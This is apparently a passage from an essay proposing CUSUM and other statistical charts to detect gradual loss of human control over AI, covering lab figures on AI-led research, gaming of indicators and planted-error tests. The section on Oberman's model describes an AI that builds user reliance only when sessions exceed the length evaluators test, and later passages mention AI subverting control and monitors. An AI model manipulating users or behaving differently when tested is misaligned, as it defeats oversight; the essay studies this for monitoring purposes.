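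The British statistician E. S. Page published an alternative in 1954, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart. Inspectors keep a running total, *S*, of how far the samples exceed the target:

*S_t* = max(0, *S_(t−1)* + *x_t* − target − *k*).

Here *x_t* is the newest sample, and *k* is an allowance that stops ordinary variation from building up. Inspectors usually set *k* at half the shift they want to detect, which is 5 grams in this case. They investigate when the total passes a limit, here 50 grams.

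| Bag | Weight (g) | Weight − target − *k* | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 997 | −8 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,012 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 1,006 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 1,018 | 13 | 21 |
| 5 | 1,009 | 4 | 25 |
| 6 | 1,003 | −2 | 23 |
| 7 | 1,014 | 9 | 32 |
| 8 | 1,011 | 6 | 38 |
| 9 | 1,016 | 11 | 49 |
| 10 | 1,008 | 3 | 52 |

The heaviest bag weighs 1,018 grams, so a Shewhart chart would show nothing wrong, but the running total passes 50 at the tenth bag. The total never goes below zero, because otherwise a run of light bags would offset later overfilling and delay its detection. To detect underfilling, inspectors swap the sample and the target in the formula.

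The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *e-Handbook of Statistical Methods* compares how many samples each chart needs on average. Its CUSUM figures below use the settings from the sugar example, but are for a chart that detects shifts in both directions.

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart chart | CUSUM chart |
|---|---|---|
| None (a false alarm) | 371 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
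| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Once the average has risen by one standard deviation, a sample crosses the Shewhart chart's limit if it is more than two standard deviations above the new average. This happens about 2.3% of the time, or once in 44 samples. The CUSUM chart detects the same shift in about 10 samples and gives fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is faster for very large shifts, so factories often use both.

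### Yearly readings and false alarms

If officials take one reading a year, those 10 samples take ten years and the 44 take 44 years. Monthly readings could cut ten years to ten months, but only if they are as precise as yearly ones. If the variation comes from counting a limited number of cases, a month's reading varies about 3.5 times as much as a year's. The same shift is then much smaller relative to the variation, and a CUSUM chart with the same settings needs about 110 months to detect it, which saves only about a year. Lowering the chart's allowance could help somewhat, but more frequent sampling helps most when each reading adds plenty of new information.

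More frequent readings also produce more frequent false alarms. If one in every 465 readings is a false alarm, an indicator gives one every 465 years with yearly data, but one every 39 years with monthly data. A government that tracked 50 indicators every month would have more than one false alarm a year, and officials might learn to ignore alarms. Raising the limit makes false alarms rarer but also delays real ones.

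### Baselines that absorb the decline

The index of human control from the first section starts at 100 and falls by 3% a year. This example assumes that its readings have a standard deviation of 5 points, but leaves out the random variation to keep the arithmetic simple. Against a fixed target of 100, a Shewhart alarm sounds in year six, when the index falls below 85. A CUSUM alarm with an allowance of 2.5 points and a limit of 25 sounds in year five. The CUSUM chart gains only a year because a continuing decline, unlike a one-off shift, soon becomes obvious.

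For this decline, the choice of baseline matters far more than the choice of chart. Suppose officials update the target every year to match the previous reading. The first year's fall of 3 points exceeds the allowance by 0.5, which is added to the running total. Later falls are smaller in points, and from year seven they no longer exceed the allowance. The total peaks at 1.7 points, so it never reaches the 25 that would trigger the alarm.

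Engineers often have good reasons to update a baseline. If an online shop's sales have doubled, for example, its fraud alarm shouldn't go off every busy day. But an automatic update incorporates changes people failed to notice as well as changes they wanted. Officials could keep the original baseline alongside the updated one and require a written reason for each update.

People also update their sense of what is normal. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) compared local temperatures across the United States with more than two billion Twitter posts. People posted less about unusual temperatures after repeated exposure to them, and their idea of normal weather seemed to be based on the weather two to eight years earlier. The temperatures still worsened their mood, so people were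 commenting less on the weather without having got used to it.

If people judged the control index in the same way, giving each of those years equal weight, the present would always look about 14% worse than normal once the decline had lasted eight years, whether the index stood at 70 or 30. The comparison is only suggestive, because everyone feels the heat, while a citizen may have no direct experience of how a tax authority makes decisions. This difference could make the loss of control even easier to miss.

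### Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of its research

AI companies have started to publish figures on how much of their own work AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. A rise that fast is easy to see without a CUSUM chart, but it is hard to work out what it means for human control.

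Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the estimate, and people supervised the work that Claude led. Models can rate far more work than people could read, but a new model might apply a different standard. Anthropic could check for this by keeping a fixed set of past projects that people have rated and having each new model rate them again. If the score for the same projects rose from 10% to 15%, part of any rise in the published figure would come from the change of rater.

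A share also hides changes in the total. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that such measures ignore how AI changes what work a company does. Suppose researchers lead 100 projects and Claude leads none. Claude then starts 35 new projects that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, which gives it 26% of the total without directly taking any from the researchers. If it had instead taken over 26 of the original 100, its share would be the same, but the researchers would have lost about a quarter of their projects. Even in the first case, the same number of people would have to supervise 135 projects instead of 100, so publishing the number of projects per supervisor would help.

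Leading a project is also different from controlling it. A manager who chooses the goal, understands the results and can stop the work can keep control even if Claude leads every step. A manager who can't follow the work could be losing control even at a share of 10%. Chin and colleagues add that control depends on whose goals we mean. Anthropic's executives could keep full control of their research while the public loses influence over it, and a figure of 26% would be compatible with that too.

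Anthropic's other two measurements cover how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, which is closer to the question of control, and how the company divides its computing power. The company also plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations verify its safety practices and monitor these figures. This matters because evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. A chart with missing readings is less reliable, particularly if a company can choose which to leave out.

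### An outside estimate of the pace

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made one such outside check by studying internal data at Anthropic for 11 weeks and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

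The estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. That range is too wide to establish how fast Anthropic is moving. It would matter less for detecting a trend if METR repeated the same method every six months, because a constant error cancels out when the estimates are compared. If METR changed the method between estimates, the pace could seem to rise from 1.4 to 2.9 even if nothing had changed at Anthropic.

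Other researchers can't fully check the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. This is much better than no access, but readers must rely on the judgement of a small team.

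### Google DeepMind's 88%

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of Google DeepMind's AI research as a whole. AI was automating parts of the work, but people remained involved. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the AI or contribute to the change.

The figure counts a change the same way whether a person spent a day on it or typed one sentence. Suppose people work on 88 of every 100 changes, for an hour each. If that later falls to five minutes each, the figure is still 88%, although people spend 92% less time on them. The figure can also stay at 88% while the number of changes grows from 100 a day to 1,000, which raises the number made without a person's help from 12 a day to 120.

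Another Google figure gives the opposite impression. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI's share of the company's new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and then to 75%, and that human developers review it. Both figures can be right, since a person may steer a change that AI writes, but quoting only one could mislead readers about how much of the work people have handed over. Neither figure shows how often reviewers reject AI-written code, or whether they would notice a serious mistake.

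Weeks after the October report, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) quoted the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, as calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in its progress. Here the term means AI helping to design, train and debug its successors. Both accounts could be true. AI might contribute a great deal while research problems get harder, leaving the overall pace unchanged, or conditions might have changed since Google collected its data. Regularly published figures that use a fixed definition would make it easier to tell whether the accounts conflict.

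Kavukcuoglu also said that AI agents now control part of the lab's computing power and choose which experiments to run with it. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, notes that Google hasn't disclosed how much they control. The share of computing power AI controls would be a better indicator of control than the share of code it writes, because whoever allocates computing power decides which ideas are tested. Google could publish that share, along with how quickly people can take the computing power back.

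### Better measures of AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a broader set of indicators. One is the capital share of research spending, meaning the share that goes to capital such as computing power rather than to staff. It resembles labour's share of national income and can be calculated from accounts that companies already keep. But it also rises when chips become more expensive, even if researchers do the same work.

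Another indicator is how researchers spend their time. A shift from designing experiments to checking AI's results would be hard to see in a count of completed projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which is evidence that people still check the code. If the bottleneck suddenly disappeared, inspectors would need to know whether Anthropic had hired more reviewers, found a better way to check code, or started checking less carefully.

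The Next Web also describes a test in which Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. These choices are closer to control than writing code, because they determine where the research goes. But the test shows only that Claude is becoming able to make them, because a company could use a very capable model without letting it set the direction.

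The paper also proposes counting incidents in which AI subverts human control. This count would be valuable, but like the totals in incident databases, it would include only detected incidents, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Companies should therefore publish both the number of real incidents and how often their monitors catch deliberate test cases.

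Indicators can also become outdated as people use AI differently. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) explains that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, so the company changed how it collects and classifies its data. The old method would have kept the series consistent but covered less and less of what people do with AI. Researchers who study trends in chat logs could run the old and new methods together for several months, measure the difference and join the two series.

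### Candidates for society at large

Labour's share of income has the longest record of any obvious indicator. Suppose it normally varies around 60% with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A CUSUM chart would detect a lasting fall to 59% in about ten years on average. It would give more false alarms than the handbook's figures imply, because those figures assume that each reading varies independently, whereas a recession or boom can push labour's share in one direction for several years. The share can also fall because house rents rise or a few companies gain monopolies, so economists would have to find the cause before blaming AI.

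Kulveit and colleagues want measures of economic decisions as well as income, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. Spending is useful to measure because it has a common unit and gives large purchases more weight than small ones. But someone has to define supervision. If a director signs a £1 billion budget each January and AI spends it with no further checks, accountants might record the whole sum as supervised.

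Counting delegated public decisions is harder still. Suppose AI issues a million parking fines and people make ten decisions about whether to go to war. AI has made more than 99.99% of the decisions, but few citizens would conclude that it runs the country. If AI made the ten decisions about war and people issued the fines, AI's share would be close to zero. Officials could weight decisions by how many people they affect and how hard they are to reverse, but they would have to publish the weights and keep them fixed for the trend to be meaningful.

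Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the complexity of laws as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them. Tax codes were baffling long before AI, so high complexity is weak evidence that people are losing control to AI. Testing understanding directly would be better. Examiners could give lawyers a new bill without AI help, ask what it would do in twenty specific cases, and compare their scores with scores for bills passed in 2020.

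#### Planting errors

An official can sign a decision without having made it. A clerk who approves 400 AI recommendations a day and rejects four might be carefully reviewing the work of an excellent AI, or might hardly be reading the recommendations. Inspectors can distinguish these cases by planting recommendations they know to be wrong. Airports already test luggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans.

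This method suits a CUSUM chart unusually well. Suppose inspectors plant 100 errors a month and clerks catch an average of 90. Random variation would give that count a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3.

If the clerks' average fell to 87, a CUSUM chart would detect it in about ten months, while a Shewhart chart would take more than three and a half years. The readings are frequent, the inspectors know roughly how much the readings should vary by chance, and the original score provides a fixed baseline. Inspectors would have to keep the planted errors equally difficult over time and make sure that none of the planted decisions took effect. They would also learn only about the kinds of error they thought to plant.

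#### Testing whether people can still take over

A drill can test whether an organisation could manage without its AI, but recording only a pass or fail can hide a gradual decline. The payments office from the first section would pass every year through year six and fail in year seven. If inspectors recorded how many trained people it had beyond the 40 it needs, they would see this surplus fall from 60 to 50 in the first year and to 40 in the second.

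Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives a mathematical account of how such reliance could grow even when AI can only give advice. The model tracks *ε*, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice:

*ε* next = (1 − *δ*) × *ε* now + *η* × (1 − *ε* now).

Here *η* is how strongly the latest advice builds reliance, and *δ* is how quickly reliance fades. Suppose someone starts with no reliance and gets one round of advice a month, with *η* at 0.04 and *δ* at 0.01. Reliance never rises by more than four percentage points in a month, but it reaches 37% after one year and 57% after two. These increases would never break a rule against rises of more than five points a month.

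Checking an AI's advice may not reveal a slow loss of control. In Oberman's model, an AI can build reliance by recommending what the person would have done anyway, such as taking the usual route to work, so no single message changes what the person does. The length of a test can also matter. In one worked example, the AI that does best at winning approval never tries to build reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16, so an evaluator who tested only 15-round sessions would find nothing wrong.

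A short window can also be a safeguard. If the AI's memory resets often enough, the AI no longer gains by building reliance, although the reset doesn't undo decisions the person has already made. The model is deliberately simplified and uses no data from real users. It also leaves out the loss of unaided skill and people who use advice to form their own plans. It may be most useful for choosing what to measure. For example, researchers could ask people to plan some decisions before seeing the AI's advice, then compare the plans with the advice over several years.

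### Delegation that does no harm

A factory that sells sugar by the kilogram has a target weight, but there is no similar target for how many tax assessments people should do by hand. If AI does assessments faster and more accurately, and officials can correct it, an alarm triggered by a drop in manual assessments will mostly indicate that the new system works.

Chin and colleagues define control by whether people can achieve their goals, so people can keep it without directly controlling the AI. A government could test this for a benefits agency by changing an eligibility rule and measuring how long claimants wait for the correct payments. If the wait grows from a month in 2027 to a year in 2035, the government is losing control, even if people still make half the decisions. The government's control may have improved if the wait falls to a day, even if AI makes nearly all the decisions.

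Chin and colleagues also warn that control can fail because information arrives too late. Wrong payments and public complaints are late signs. The clerks' score on planted errors and the number of spare trained staff can fall much earlier. It is also easier to say which direction is good for these measures than for the amount of delegation, although a government might reasonably decide that some old skills aren't worth the cost of keeping.

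### Gaming the figures

Once an indicator affects what organisations may do, they have a reason to improve the indicator instead of the thing it measures. In a current dispute over how to slow AI development, for example, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would agree not to cross each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models.

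Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, shares Anthropic's figures for the same measure and calls it an excellent research tool, but sees problems with using it as a limit. The measure leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems, so a company at the limit could keep making its models more capable by putting more effort into that stage. Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game.

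Public bodies could respond in the same way to a rule that people must make half of all decisions. An agency might split one routine human decision into five steps and count each one, or have clerks press a button to approve whatever the AI recommends. Planted errors are harder to game if managers don't know which cases are tests. Using several indicators also helps, because if an agency raised its count of human decisions by rushing its clerks, they would probably catch fewer errors.

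### No agreed danger level

The sugar factory's 50-gram limit depends on how much the weights normally vary and how many false alarms the inspectors will tolerate. Factories set separate limits, called specification limits, for what customers will accept. A machine can therefore drift enough to trigger an alarm while every bag is still fit for sale, or run steadily while producing bags that nobody should buy.

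Governments could set the first kind of limit for human control over AI fairly soon, after a few years of readings, but they have almost no basis for setting the second. Sahoo gives no value for the threshold in the simulation, and Kulveit and colleagues give none for society as a whole. An alarm should therefore start an investigation, but it would be weak grounds on its own for shutting anything down.

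A danger level is easier to set for a single service. The payments office needs 40 trained people, and an electricity company can work out how many engineers it needs to restart the grid by hand. For each service, a government could decide now to send in outside inspectors after a first alarm and, if they confirm a decline, to give no more work to AI until the service has reversed it. If officials wait until the alarm sounds, they will choose the danger level after years of getting used to the decline.
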